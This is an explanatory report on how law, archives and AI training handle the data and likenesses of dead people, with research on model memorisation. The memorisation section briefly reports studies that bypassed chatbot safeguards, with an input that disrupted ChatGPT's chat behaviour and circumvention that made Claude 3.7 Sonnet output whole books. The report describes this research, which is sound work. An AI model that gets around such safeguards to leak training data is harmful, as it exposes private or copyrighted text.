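A German statute from 1907 gives private people a simpler tool. For ten years after a person's death, anyone who distributes or publicly displays their picture needs the relatives' consent, with exceptions for matters of contemporary history and some art. The person doesn't need to have been famous or have a commercially valuable image, and a lifelike generated image would probably count as a picture. But "relatives" here means the spouse or registered partner and the children, or the parents if there is no spouse, partner or child, so Anna's sister is left out again.

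Criminal law would help her more. Gravely disparaging the memory of a dead person is punishable by a fine or up to two years in prison. Relatives normally have to ask for a prosecution, and siblings can do so if there is no spouse or child and the parents are dead. So she could complain to prosecutors about a replica that viciously degraded Anna, but she could not use the 1907 law against a flattering replica in an advertisement.

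### China and Denmark

Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to the person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. If there is no spouse or child and the parents have died, other close relatives, including siblings, can sue. The article sets no fixed term, so in practice the protection lasts as long as there are close relatives who can sue. Other articles prohibit forging somebody's likeness with information technology and extend similar protection to voices.

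Article 994 is wider than any of the American laws, because it covers privacy and insult as well as imitation and doesn't require commercial value. But only the family can bring a claim, so it can't help when the family makes the replica. In March 2024 the father of Qiao Renliang, a singer who died in 2016, publicly demanded the removal of AI videos, made without asking the family, in which his son seemed to address his fans. If the parents had commissioned the videos and a close friend had objected, the friend would have had no claim under Article 994.

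Denmark's government has proposed using copyright law. Its draft, published for consultation in July 2025, would forbid people to share realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent until 50 years after the imitated person's death. It would cover private people and exempt satire and parody. Danish data protection law protects a dead person's records for 10 years, so the draft would protect Anna's face for 40 years longer than her medical notes.

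### Are the dead "existing persons"?

The EU's AI Act requires people in every member state who use an AI system professionally to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. On a literal reading, Anna is no longer an existing person, so a fake video of her would need no label.

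The surrounding wording suggests that "existing" persons need not be alive. "Existing" also applies to events, and most events that anybody would want to fake are over. It makes more sense to read the word as excluding invented people and places. The German version supports this reading because it uses *wirkliche* ("real"), and all the language versions carry equal authority. The rule's purpose also supports it, because viewers can be fooled about a dead president as easily as about a living one. A court could still limit the word to living people, particularly if a regulator wanted to fine someone on the basis of an ambiguous word.

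Anna's family would gain little even if the wide reading were accepted, because the rule requires a label, not consent. A well-labelled replica of Anna advertising a hospice would comply. The rule also doesn't apply to people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and obviously artistic or satirical works need only a discreet disclosure.

### Martin Luther King and Robin Williams on Sora

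On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, along with an app for sharing the results. Living people had to give permission before others could put them in a video, but OpenAI made an exception for historical figures. Users quickly filled the app with videos of dead celebrities. Some showed Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech.

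On 6 October, Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, saying it was not what he would have wanted. Bernice King replied that she felt the same about her father. OpenAI at first said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block their likeness. On 16 October, it issued a joint statement with King's father's estate, saying it had paused videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. From then on, any authorised representative or estate owner could opt out.

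Neither family had to go to court, and it isn't clear that either would have won. Williams lived in California, where AB 1836 had been in force for nine months. His heirs would have had to show that a clip lasting a few seconds was an expressive work and not satire, and a court would have had to decide whether the user or OpenAI had produced it. Zelda Williams might not have been the right person to bring the case, because her father had left his publicity rights to a charitable foundation. He had also barred their commercial exploitation until 2039. His instructions and her wishes seem to agree, but a court would look first to the foundation.

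King's estate had a strong record in Georgia, where it had won the case over the plastic busts, but that case was about merchandise. Users could have argued that videos of a political leader, even cruel ones, were protected commentary. OpenAI avoided the question by blocking all videos of King during its pause, including any that a history teacher might have made for a lesson. An opt-out that depends on the estate protects King's dignity only when the estate chooses to use it, and this estate approved the truck advertisement.

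The policy also left each family to find out about the videos, identify the right representative and write to OpenAI. By then, copies had usually spread to other platforms. The October statement did not mention private people who had died. OpenAI has since supported NO FAKES, and in March 2026 announced that it was shutting down Sora. The opt-outs bound only OpenAI, so families who had used them would have to start again with the makers of other video generators.

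### Anna's voice and Anna's words

A company could train a model on every video Anna ever posted without breaching most of these laws, because they apply when somebody publishes or sells an imitation. NO FAKES makes people liable for replicas and for tools built to imitate particular people, but it doesn't cover what goes into a training set. The 1907 German law covers distributing or displaying a picture, which a company doesn't do by feeding it into a model on its own servers. A lawyer in California might argue that a voice used in training has been used "in" a product, but legislators wrote the statute with goods like mugs and T-shirts in mind. Tennessee's rule on software goes furthest, but it still depends on the software's main purpose.

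Text is another gap, because the definition of a digital replica in NO FAKES requires a voice or a visual likeness. A chatbot that writes exactly as Anna wrote, with her jokes and her spelling mistakes, is therefore not a replica. The older publicity statutes can be more useful here because they also cover names and photographs. A chatbot on Character.AI used the name and photograph of Jennifer Crecente, who had lived in Texas before she was murdered. Texas protects a dead person's name and photograph for 50 years, but only if they have commercial value, so her father would have had to argue that his daughter's name did. He complained publicly instead, and Character.AI removed the chatbot.

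These laws also don't protect the secrets in Anna's blog and hospital notes. A model's output could reveal to a stranger that she never finished her degree, or which gene she carried, without imitating her. The American publicity laws would then give her sister no claim, even in Tennessee. In China her sister might have one, because Article 994 covers privacy, but only if Anna has no surviving spouse, child or parent.

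## How do archives and hospitals decide when to open records of the dead?

The hospital or archive that holds Anna's medical notes will refuse to show them to strangers for decades, a protection her blog lacks. Archivists set the length of this restriction, called the closure period, by estimating when a record can no longer harm anyone. They disagree about this estimate and about whether to count from the date of the record or the date of death.

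### Seventy-two years for the American census

The US government releases the names and answers in each census 72 years after collecting them. The interval more likely comes from the timing of a records transfer than from the length of a lifetime when officials chose it, an explanation that Jessie Kratz, the historian of the US National Archives, often heard, according to LAist (2022). In 1942 the Census Bureau transferred its records for 1790 to 1870 to the archives, which opened them when the newest were 72 years old. The two agencies wrote the same interval into an agreement in 1952, according to the US National Archives (2022).

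The Bureau later tried to get out of the agreement. In 1972, just before the 1900 census was due to open, it argued that it had promised people confidentiality and that census records should stay closed forever, but the attorney general decided against it. From late 1973 the archives admitted approved historical, legal and genealogical researchers, who had to work in its buildings and could copy almost nothing. The archives dropped these conditions in 1977, and Congress wrote the 72-year rule into law in 1978. The Census Bureau's *The 72-Year Rule* gives one exception, which lets the person named in the record or their legal heir request it earlier. If Anna was American, her heirs could ask for her 2020 entry now, while a historian would have to wait until 2092.

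Many people are still alive when their census records open under the rule. Babies counted in 1950 were about 72 when the archives opened that census in April 2022. Opening a census also makes its records far easier to search and copy than it did in 1973. The archives put the 1950 census online on the first day, with a name index produced by handwriting-recognition software, and offered the whole collection for bulk download.

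Genealogists consider even 72 years too long. Several readers who commented on the archives' history of the 72-year rule wanted 50 years instead. One 70-year-old hoped to live until 2032, when the 1960 census opens, because it will be the first to list them.

### A hundred years in Britain

The 1921 census of England and Wales opened after 100 years, which British archives treat as the longest a person is likely to live. A few people live longer, and Findmypast's *What about people in the 1921 Census who are still alive?* explains how they can have their entries taken down. Archivists can open part of a record. They released the 1911 census in 2009, three years early, but kept the column on disabilities and mental illness closed until 2012.

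Government files often mention adults without giving their ages. The National Archives in London presumes that such a person was at least 16 when the file was made, so 84 of the 100 years remain from that date. In its guidance, the National Archives of Scotland assumes a closure period of 75 years for an adult and 100 for a child, so it could open a file about the same adult nine years sooner.

These calculations protect people who may still be alive, so they don't justify keeping a file closed once everyone in it is certainly dead. Medical records stay closed for a different reason.

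### What dead patients might have minded

The National Archives' *Access to NHS Records transferred to places of deposit* (2011) recommends that archives holding old hospital records keep a dead patient's medical information closed until 100 years after the last date on the record. Since freedom of information law replaced the old statutory closure periods in 2005, archivists have had to justify the closure by arguing that earlier release would be a breach of confidence that somebody could sue over.

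The guidance accepts that releasing records can't directly affect a dead patient. Like the French courts in the Mitterrand case, it relies mainly on the feelings of surviving relatives and on patients' trust in their doctors. It notes that there is little research on what patients think about confidentiality after death. It argues that a patient can only have worried about people who were alive at the time of the treatment, so the worry has no basis once those people have died too. It sets the closure period at 100 years partly because that was the rule before 2005, so patients who thought about the matter would have expected it.

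An archive can release medical information earlier if the patient was born more than 150 years ago and never asked for secrecy, the condition was neither strongly hereditary nor sexually transmitted, and acquaintances would probably have known about it. It could release a record of a broken leg under these conditions, but not one of Huntington's disease, which is strongly inherited. An archive can normally open a list of a patient's belongings immediately, unless the list comes from a mental hospital, where it would reveal that the person had been treated for mental illness.

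Relatives do not have to wait so long. NHS England's *Access to the health and care records of deceased people* (2022, updated November 2024) says a personal representative will usually get access. The hospital can still withhold anything the patient asked to keep private, and it must consider withholding facts about other people. If Anna's sister is her executor, she can probably read the hospice notes within weeks, except for anything Anna told the staff to keep from her.

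Few medical records will survive long enough for a historian to see them. General practitioners in England must keep a dead patient's record for ten years. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services says its privacy rule does not require hospitals to keep records at all. Destroying a record protects the patient better than any closure period, but it also prevents anyone from learning from the record.

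### When nobody knows whether the patient died

A hospital's file on a discharged patient often doesn't record when the patient died. Royal Berkshire Archives' *Protecting Our Past* (2025) describes how staff deal with this for Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. They close a patient's records for 100 years after the death or, if they don't know when the patient died, for 160 years after the birth. The file of a man born in 1890 opens in 2040 if he is known to have died in 1940, but in 2050 if he was discharged and his date of death is unknown.

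The same archive is less strict with Fair Mile, an ordinary psychiatric hospital, whose records open 100 years after they were written. The University of Edinburgh's *Restrictions on Access* also sets a 100-year closure when it isn't known whether a person is alive. All these archives treat missing information as a reason to keep a file closed. A company that crawls the web normally collects a page even when it can't tell whether the person described is alive.

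| Record | Closed for | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| US census | 72 years | The census |
| 1921 census of England and Wales | 100 years | The census |
| British government file naming an adult of unknown age | Often 84 years | The end of the file |
| British patient file in an archive | 100 years | The last date on the record |
| Broadmoor patient file | 100 years, or 160 | The death, or the birth if the death is unknown |
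| US hospital record | 50 years | The death |

### Fifty years under HIPAA

The 50-year limit in the last row of the table comes from HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Until 2013, the law's protection of dead patients had no end date. HHS says the limit is meant to balance the privacy of surviving relatives against the needs of archivists, biographers and historians. During the 50 years, a personal representative exercises the dead person's rights. A hospital may also tell relatives and friends what is relevant to their part in the patient's care, unless it knows the patient would have objected.

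Researchers can get access to the records much sooner. Accountable's *Are Medical Records Protected After Death?*, a guide by a company that sells compliance software, lists the conditions. Researchers must state that they need the information and will use it only for research on dead people, and must provide proof of death if the hospital asks. They don't need permission from the family or a waiver from an ethics board. So for the first 50 years after death, a patient's records have at least as much protection from a curious neighbour as a living patient's records do, but less protection from a researcher.

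A hospital might be able to use this route to train a model on the notes of patients who had died, if the project counted as research. The hospital couldn't use it for a mix of living and dead patients' notes, which is what most developers of medical models want.

The 50-year limit also applies regardless of what the record contains. If Anna died in 2026, HIPAA would stop protecting her notes in 2076, when a niece who carries the same gene might still be alive. HHS's *FAQ 1502* confirms that family history in a living patient's own record stays protected, however long ago the relative died. So a hospital could publish the gene from Anna's file but would have to keep it confidential in her niece's.

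### Reading rooms, donors and ethics codes

Archivists can let particular people see particular records before a closure period ends. Relatives of Fair Mile patients have to prove the family connection. Broadmoor Hospital decides what, if anything, to release from its records, and only archive staff may copy out the permitted details, so relatives never handle the file. Even open records have some protection in a reading room, where visitors order a few files at a time and work in front of staff.

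Donors can set conditions too. Royal Berkshire Archives tries to persuade them to allow access, but will accept reasonable restrictions to secure a collection that might otherwise be lost. Courts can override such promises. Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that their interviews would stay secret until they died. From 2011, Northern Ireland's police sought the recordings through the American courts, which ordered the college to hand over some of them.

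Professional codes give archivists principles for these decisions. Under the Society of American Archivists' code, members should restrict access where privacy requires it, particularly for people who had no say in whether a record was made, kept or shown, as is the case for most hospital patients. Under the International Council of Museums' 2004 code, museums should respect the beliefs of the communities that human remains and sacred objects came from, and respond quickly when a community asks for something to be taken off display. Neither code sets how many years records should stay closed or binds technology companies.

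### Closing a record again

An archive can close a file again after opening it. Under the *Reclosure Policy* of The National Archives in London, last reviewed in October 2025, anyone can report sensitive information in an open record. Staff may withdraw the file while they assess it, and a panel considers blacking out passages before closing the whole file. The policy gives post-mortem reports and crime scene photographs as examples of potentially harmful material.

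The policy does little about copies. Anyone who already has a copy must follow data protection law when using it, but in Britain that law covers only the living. If the archives reclosed a post-mortem report on a man with no surviving relatives, someone who had photographed it the year before could probably keep using the photograph.

Historians worry more about losing the originals. In *A move to make Parliament’s archives more accessible could do the opposite*, McClean counted 45 reclosures in 2019 and 470 in 2023, with thousands more records withdrawn for review. The affected records included Foreign Office papers on the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya and files on well-documented criminal cases. A reclosure can also stop other scholars from checking a published book against its sources. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Kenedi v. Hungary* (2009) that access to original documents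 for legitimate historical research is an essential element of free expression.

Records can stay closed on privacy grounds long after there is any good reason for it. The archive at Bad Arolsen in Germany holds Nazi and Allied documents on some 17 million people, including concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers. The governments that supervised it kept historians out until 2007, partly because of German privacy concerns. By then most of the survivors had died, some without learning what the files contained about their relatives. The archive has since put millions of the documents online.

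### Testimony that people wanted others to hear

Holocaust survivors who recorded their testimony generally wanted strangers to hear it. Closing the recordings would go against their wishes, so the people who look after the recordings care more about keeping the testimony accurate than keeping it secret.

The USC Shoah Foundation holds more than 50,000 video testimonies. For its Dimensions in Testimony project, survivors spent days answering hundreds of questions on camera. Visitors can ask a survivor's image a question, and software selects a recorded answer to match. The software can choose a poor match, but it can't make the survivor say something new, as a generative model could. The foundation has in effect ruled out generated speech for these witnesses, even though it might be more fluent.

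The Auschwitz Memorial has publicly objected to Facebook pages that published AI-generated pictures of supposed victims in 2025. Some of the pictures came with invented names and life stories, and others were based on the memorial's own posts about real prisoners. The memorial called this a dangerous distortion that disrespected the dead. Even a sympathetic picture can do harm, because Holocaust deniers can point to one exposed fake to cast doubt on genuine photographs. No closure period would have helped, because the memorial publishes the real prisoners' names and photographs so that people will remember them.

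### Names that a community stops saying

In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, people avoid saying the name, seeing the picture or hearing the voice of someone who has recently died. They may do so for days or years, depending on the community and the family. Australian archives and broadcasters put warnings before such material. Under protocols that a network of Indigenous library and archive workers first published in 1995, institutions should consult the communities concerned about how to handle it.

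When the actor David Gulpilil died in November 2021, Australian media called him David Dalaithngu for the first few days, at his family's request. The family then allowed them to use his usual name again.

A European closure period keeps private material secret until enough time has passed. Under the Australian practice, restriction begins at the death and can cover even a photograph that was on television the week before. The family or community decides when the restriction ends, so an archivist can't calculate the date in advance.

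This practice is difficult to reproduce in a generative model. A warning lets a reader avoid a photograph, but a crawler copies the photograph with or without the warning. An image generator could later produce the dead person's face for a relative who had asked for something else. The developer could temporarily block a name, as OpenAI did with Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora, but the family would have to know whom to ask.

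### Suicide notes with the names changed

Some archives and hospitals have deliberately turned records of the dead into data for software. In 2011 the organisers of the i2b2 challenge, a competition in processing medical language, gave 24 teams 1,319 suicide notes. *Sentiment Analysis in Health and Well-Being*, a review of the field, explains that annotators had marked sentences using 16 labels, such as guilt, love and instructions. The teams built software to assign the labels.

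The psychologist Edwin Shneidman and researchers at Cincinnati Children's Hospital had collected the notes, the oldest from around 1950. The writers were dead and had never agreed to this use, so the hospital's ethics board approved the project instead. The organisers called every woman Jane and every man John, gave them all the surname Johnson, moved the dates and replaced each address with the hospital's. They recruited annotators from support groups for people who had lost someone to suicide, which gave bereaved people a part in the work but could not replace the writers' consent.

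The anonymisation should stop a stranger from identifying a writer whose note was never published, but a widow who had kept the original would still recognise the anonymised version, because the rest of the wording is unchanged. *Revealing semantic and emotional structure of suicide notes with cognitive network science* analysed a smaller collection with weaker protection, made up of 139 notes taken from newspapers, books and diaries. The collection's compilers also changed names and places, but anyone who searched for an unusual sentence might find the newspaper article that gives the real ones.

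Researchers can do more when the people concerned may still be alive. *Emotion Classification in Japanese Cancer Survivor Interview Narratives* describes software trained on interviews that cancer survivors had given to a website. The survivors had agreed to research use, but the researchers recognised that the survivors might not have expected this to include language models. They posted an opt-out notice on the website before starting, and nobody opted out. They also anonymised the transcripts before training. Like the notice to Skyblog's users, though, the opt-out notice could not reach anyone who had already died.

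### Hospital records that need the dead

MIMIC is probably the best-known set of hospital records for AI research. It comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and covers hundreds of thousands of patients, including many who died in intensive care or after going home. An ethics board waived the need for the patients' consent. The database's makers removed names and shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, which keeps the intervals between events but hides when they happened.

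Medical researchers have a strong argument for including patients who died. *Temporal Analysis of Patient-Centered Sentiment in Clinical Notes* used MIMIC to study the tone of notes about people with mental health conditions, and compared it with deaths after discharge. That comparison required records of patients who died. The data didn't distinguish suicides from other deaths, and the researchers asked for larger studies to test the link. Software meant to warn doctors that a patient is getting worse also needs training data from patients whose decline nobody stopped.

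Anyone who wants the notes must complete a course in research ethics and sign an agreement not to identify patients or pass the data on. PhysioNet, the MIT-based service that distributes MIMIC, has told users that the agreement forbids pasting the notes into ordinary online chatbots, because the company running the chatbot would receive them. It also tells users to treat any model trained on the notes as sensitive and to share it only under the same terms as the data, since the model might reveal text it was trained on. If Anna's notes were in MIMIC, a researcher could therefore train a model on them but could not post it online for anyone to use.

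### Twelve million blogs in a reading room

The Skyblog deposit at France's national library is much closer to ordinary AI training data. It holds about 12.6 million of the 33 million blogs created on the platform. These blogs and a set of personal pages from the internet provider Orange added 1.9 billion web addresses to the library's collections, according to BnF (2024). Many of the bloggers were teenagers at the time. The École nationale des chartes, which leads the research on the collection, has warned that drawing attention to individual profiles could raise ethical problems.

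BnF does some things a careful company would avoid. Its crawler may ignore robots.txt, the file in which a website asks crawlers to stay away from certain pages. BnF justifies this by citing its legal duty to preserve the web and noting that the pages are already public. It also won't delete archived blogs. If Anna had kept a Skyblog at fifteen, her sister couldn't have the archived copy erased, though BnF says it may restrict access in exceptional cases.

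The library is much stricter about who can use the copies, which are not online. Readers have to register and visit the library or a partner institution, where they look at one blog at a time and software prevents them from downloading files or taking screenshots.

Researchers who want to analyse the collection by machine need a separate agreement. Bermès and Hervieu, in *La machine voit-elle le kitsch?* (2026), use one to study the leopard print, glitter and dolphins that decorated the blogs. One team member has a computer for extracting material from the archive, and the agreement allows the team to export data under secure conditions. They are sorting 50,000 images, about 0.005% of the collection, with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. They may later fine-tune CLIP on the results. The library would then have to decide whether the altered model can leave its secure system,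 as PhysioNet has already had to do for models trained on medical notes.

The library's rules apply only to its own copy. Volunteers from a group called Archive Team also saved part of the platform before it closed, according to the group's *Skyblog*.

### Once a record is online

AI developers could borrow some of these safeguards, which work because the institution acts before anyone else has a copy. If an archive blacks out a name before publishing a document, the name is missing from every later copy, including any in a training set. Agreements like MIMIC's can cover models as well as files, and secure systems like the French library's let software analyse material without putting it on the open web.

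Closure periods work badly for web pages used as training data. The web has existed only since the early 1990s, so a developer who presumed that everyone lived for 100 years and closed each page accordingly could use almost none of it before the 2090s. A developer could instead exclude particular kinds of record, such as patient notes and post-mortem reports, without working out anyone's date of death.

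Supervision and case-by-case judgment fail almost completely once records are on a public website. An archivist can ask a visitor why they want a file and show them only part of it, but a website sends the same page to a grieving cousin and to a crawler. Taking the page down prevents new copies from being made from it but doesn't remove existing ones, such as the twelve copies of Anna's obituary.

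Libraries have begun to set rules for AI companies, and the rules differ widely. In 2024 the Dutch national library said it would not let commercial AI developers harvest its websites, which include a large collection of digitised newspapers. In June 2025 Harvard's library released almost a million scanned books for AI training. The books were out of copyright, and because they had been published, they contained few secrets of the kind found in a patient's file. Releasing a century of family notices from local newspapers would be a harder decision, even though they were published too.

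Developers could more easily follow the advice of Norfolk Record Office, a county archive in England. During the pandemic, it suggested that people collecting material about the pandemic should treat the recently dead like the living, because naming the dead also identifies their families. A developer who applied this to a training set would remove Anna's diagnosis wherever they would remove a living patient's.

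## Do models memorise and repeat end-of-life and bereavement data?

A model trained on a page about Anna's diagnosis may never repeat it, because models retain only a small part of their training text in recoverable form. Researchers have measured how well models memorise novels, made-up biographies and hospital records. No published study appears to have measured this for obituaries, condolences or death records, so any estimate of the risk to Anna's data has to be inferred from experiments on other material.

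If a chatbot outputs a private detail about a person's death, that doesn't prove the model memorised it. The model may have inferred the detail from other information or made up something plausible, and a stranger reading the answer couldn't tell which.

### Giving a model the start of a passage

To test for memorisation, researchers usually enter the first part of a passage from the training data and check whether the model continues with the exact wording of the rest. A common version requires the next 50 tokens to match, which is a little under forty words. For Anna's obituary, a tester would enter the opening, with her name, age and town, and check whether the model produced the sentence about the hospice.

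Most studies have tested each passage once, with the model set to choose the most probable token at every step. Chatbots usually pick at random among the likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that a single try misses passages the model has memorised. In one example, the most probable continuation matched the original for 36 tokens and then differed, because the correct next token was only the second most likely. With random sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage, so a user would need about six tries on average.

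The risk over many tries follows from the risk in one. If a single answer reproduces the passage with probability *q*, it fails to do so with probability 1 − *q*. The chance that *n* independent answers all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

| Chance that one answer reproduces the passage | After 100 answers | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
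|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

A persistent stranger could therefore obtain a passage that an ordinary user would almost never see, but would also have to recognise it. Hayes and colleagues point out that a thief who extracts card numbers can find out which ones work. The stranger has no such way to check a sentence about Anna's last week, and the other 999 answers might include plausible sentences that are false.

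The test also assumes that the stranger already has the beginning of the passage. Somebody who can type out the first forty words of Anna's obituary has probably read the rest. The result shows what a model has retained, which matters for the legal argument about whether its weights contain personal data, but it is weaker evidence of what a stranger would find out.

### From email addresses to whole books

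In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of text samples with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 that looked memorised. More than 600 were training text. Some contained the names, phone numbers and email addresses of real people, and some of this text appeared in only one training document. A 2023 follow-up study found that memorisation increased with the size of the model, the number of copies of the text in the training data and the length of the prompt.

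GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, whereas companies train modern chatbots to hold a conversation and refuse some requests. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to extract training text from language models without using any knowledge of that text in their prompts. They extracted gigabytes of it from openly available models. ChatGPT revealed little at first, but when they used an input that disrupted its chat behaviour, it output training text at 150 times the normal rate. The chat training had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it. A version of the study appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, when the ChatGPT model it tested was already old.

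Later work has concentrated on books because of the copyright lawsuits. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) looked for passages from a set of books in models that anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but there were striking exceptions, such as the first Harry Potter novel. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported in *Extracting books from production language models* that they had also extracted text from four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Once the researchers had got around its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes output whole books almost word for word. By their measure, they recovered up to 95.8% of a book in long matching stretches.

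Companies have since replaced all four models, and the results don't transfer directly to newer ones. They show that commercial safeguards couldn't be relied on to stop models from reproducing memorised text. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model would reproduce Anna's blog, because the web holds many copies and quotations of a bestseller, while her blog has a few hundred readers.

### Twelve obituaries and one blog post

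The experiment closest to Anna's case used invented people. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) wrote short biographies from a template, each with nine details such as a birthplace, university, birthday and email address. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in a large collection of web text, then trained models on it from scratch. Because the number of copies was random, differences in memorisation must come from how often a biography appeared, not from some texts being easier to learn.

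After training on 16 copies of a biography, a model with 8 billion weights could identify a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the name. So a cousin who knew Anna's age, town and former school might get the name of the hospice from such a model, but a stranger who knew only her name probably wouldn't. A common name would make it harder still, though the experiment didn't test that.

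Anna's obituary is on twelve sites, which falls between the 4-copy and 16-copy conditions, but the copies differ slightly from site to site. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. If each of the other eleven versions added that much, the obituary would have the effect of 1 + 11 × 0.8 = 9.8 exact copies. This is an upper estimate, because heavily edited versions would add less. Shilov and colleagues also found that near-copies are very common in real training data and that the usual methods for removing duplicates leave them in.

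The size of the whole collection also affects memorisation. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and otherwise matching models memorised less when trained on the larger one. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. If only the proportion mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, and a dozen obituaries would be too small a share of the data to be memorised. But larger models need fewer copies to memorise a text, and many commercial models are much larger than the ones in this experiment. Nobody has published the equivalent test at commercial scale.

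Anna's obituary is therefore probably at more risk than a blog post that appears once, but the evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on either risk. The GPT-2 study showed that even text that appears only once isn't safe. Wei and colleagues also found that one copy of some test questions was enough to improve a model's answers to them.

Counting copies of each post would understate the risk from Anna's blog, because she mentions her diagnosis in nearly every entry, in different words. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on reworded biographies instead of exact copies, it could still supply the personal details. At high numbers of copies, the larger model was better at answering from a name alone when trained on reworded text than on identical text. A model might therefore learn Anna's diagnosis from her blog without being able to reproduce any of its sentences. The post about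 her degree is probably safer, because she admitted it only once.

Shilov and colleagues seem to disagree, describing memorisation as mostly of wording rather than meaning. The two studies probably measured different things. A model that has seen only paraphrases of a passage can be poor at retaining its wording, yet still answer a question about the fact the paraphrases share. That fact matters more to Anna's family than the wording, so a test that counts only exact repetition would understate the risk to them.

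How much a model retains of a text also depends on when in training it is given the text. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a model given the inserted texts only in the first quarter of its training had forgotten them by the end, while one given them only in the last quarter retained more than usual. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so the model has less time to forget the text used for it. If Anna's chatbot company fine-tuned a model on her conversations, this timing would raise the risk that the model retained them, although the experiment covered only pretraining.

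### Are the dead in the training data?

Training data almost certainly includes obituaries, but nobody seems to have counted them. *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries* (Markowitz et al., 2025) examines American notices published over 30 years. They came from Legacy.com, where families post obituaries and share memories, according to Popular Science's *What 38 million obituaries reveal*. If each was about 400 tokens long, they would total some 15 billion tokens, equivalent to about 0.1% of Llama 3's training data. This estimate gives an idea of the size of the genre, but it doesn't show that Meta, or anyone else, trained on those pages.

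Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the public web, supplies data for many training sets, including C4, a widely used collection of filtered English text. There appears to be no published count of obituaries, memorial pages or condolences in either. Van Kempen and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT and Replika don't provide one, because they examined how the chatbots handled details a user had just typed in, not training data.

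The most thorough recent audit of personal data in a training set, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), shows how such a count might work. The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images, used software to flag possible personal information, and checked the flagged items by hand. They found passports, credit cards and a picture of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. They also found 168 CVs that they could match to real people online, and from these they estimated that the full collection held at least 136,000 such CVs.

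Their search had no category for death notices or memorial photographs, and when they counted mentions of famous people, they removed the dead by hand. These choices make sense for an audit based on privacy laws that mostly protect the living, but even the researchers who looked hardest for personal data left out the dead. Searching the same sample for phrases such as "in loving memory" would be a simple extension.

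When a family takes a picture down from the web, its caption stays in CommonPool. The dataset's makers distribute web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. By April 2025, 21.4% of the image links in the sample no longer worked, often because the page had gone, but the captions remained. If Anna's sister deleted a photograph captioned with Anna's full name and the name of the hospice, later users of the dataset would still get the caption, though not the photograph.

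In one known case, an artist who goes by Lapine searched LAION-5B in 2022 and found photographs of her own face from her medical file. LAION-5B is an earlier image collection that companies have used to train image generators. She said that her doctor took the photographs in 2013, that she had consented only to his use of them, and that he died in 2018. She suspected that they had left his practice after his death. Hong and colleagues report that when she asked for their removal, one of LAION's developers replied that the dataset didn't host the images and that the website was responsible. Archives and hospitals plan for how to handle records when a patient dies, but these records apparently became vulnerable because the doctor keeping them died.

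Hong and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Carlini and others got image generators to output more than a thousand training pictures. In some cases, entering the original caption was enough to produce an almost identical image. But finding a photograph in a training set doesn't prove that a model can reproduce it. A picture of Anna in the hospice would be most at risk if many sites had copied it with the same caption.

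### What a hospital's model repeated

The first well-known test on clinical notes was fairly reassuring. In 2021, Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on notes from the Boston hospital database MIMIC, with invented names added. They then tried to get the model to link patients to their conditions. Simple methods failed, but the researchers warned that more advanced ones might succeed. The result is also weak evidence about chatbots, because BERT wasn't designed to write long passages.

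A more recent study of models that do write text found much more. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 to diagnose diseases using the records of 10,000 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven health system, deliberately leaving in the identifying details. When they prompted the model with the beginnings of the records, its output contained 3,192 genuine identifiers, including 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to staff, since the example they give is a doctor's signature.

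The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original notes. They found 98 further sensitive items that the standard definition of an identifier leaves out. These included 19 references to alcohol or drug use and other histories of abuse, 32 references to the person who had given the patient's medical history, such as a daughter, and two items classed as "family trauma". In the "family trauma" example, which the researchers altered to protect the patient, a woman said that her father had died and that she could not go on.

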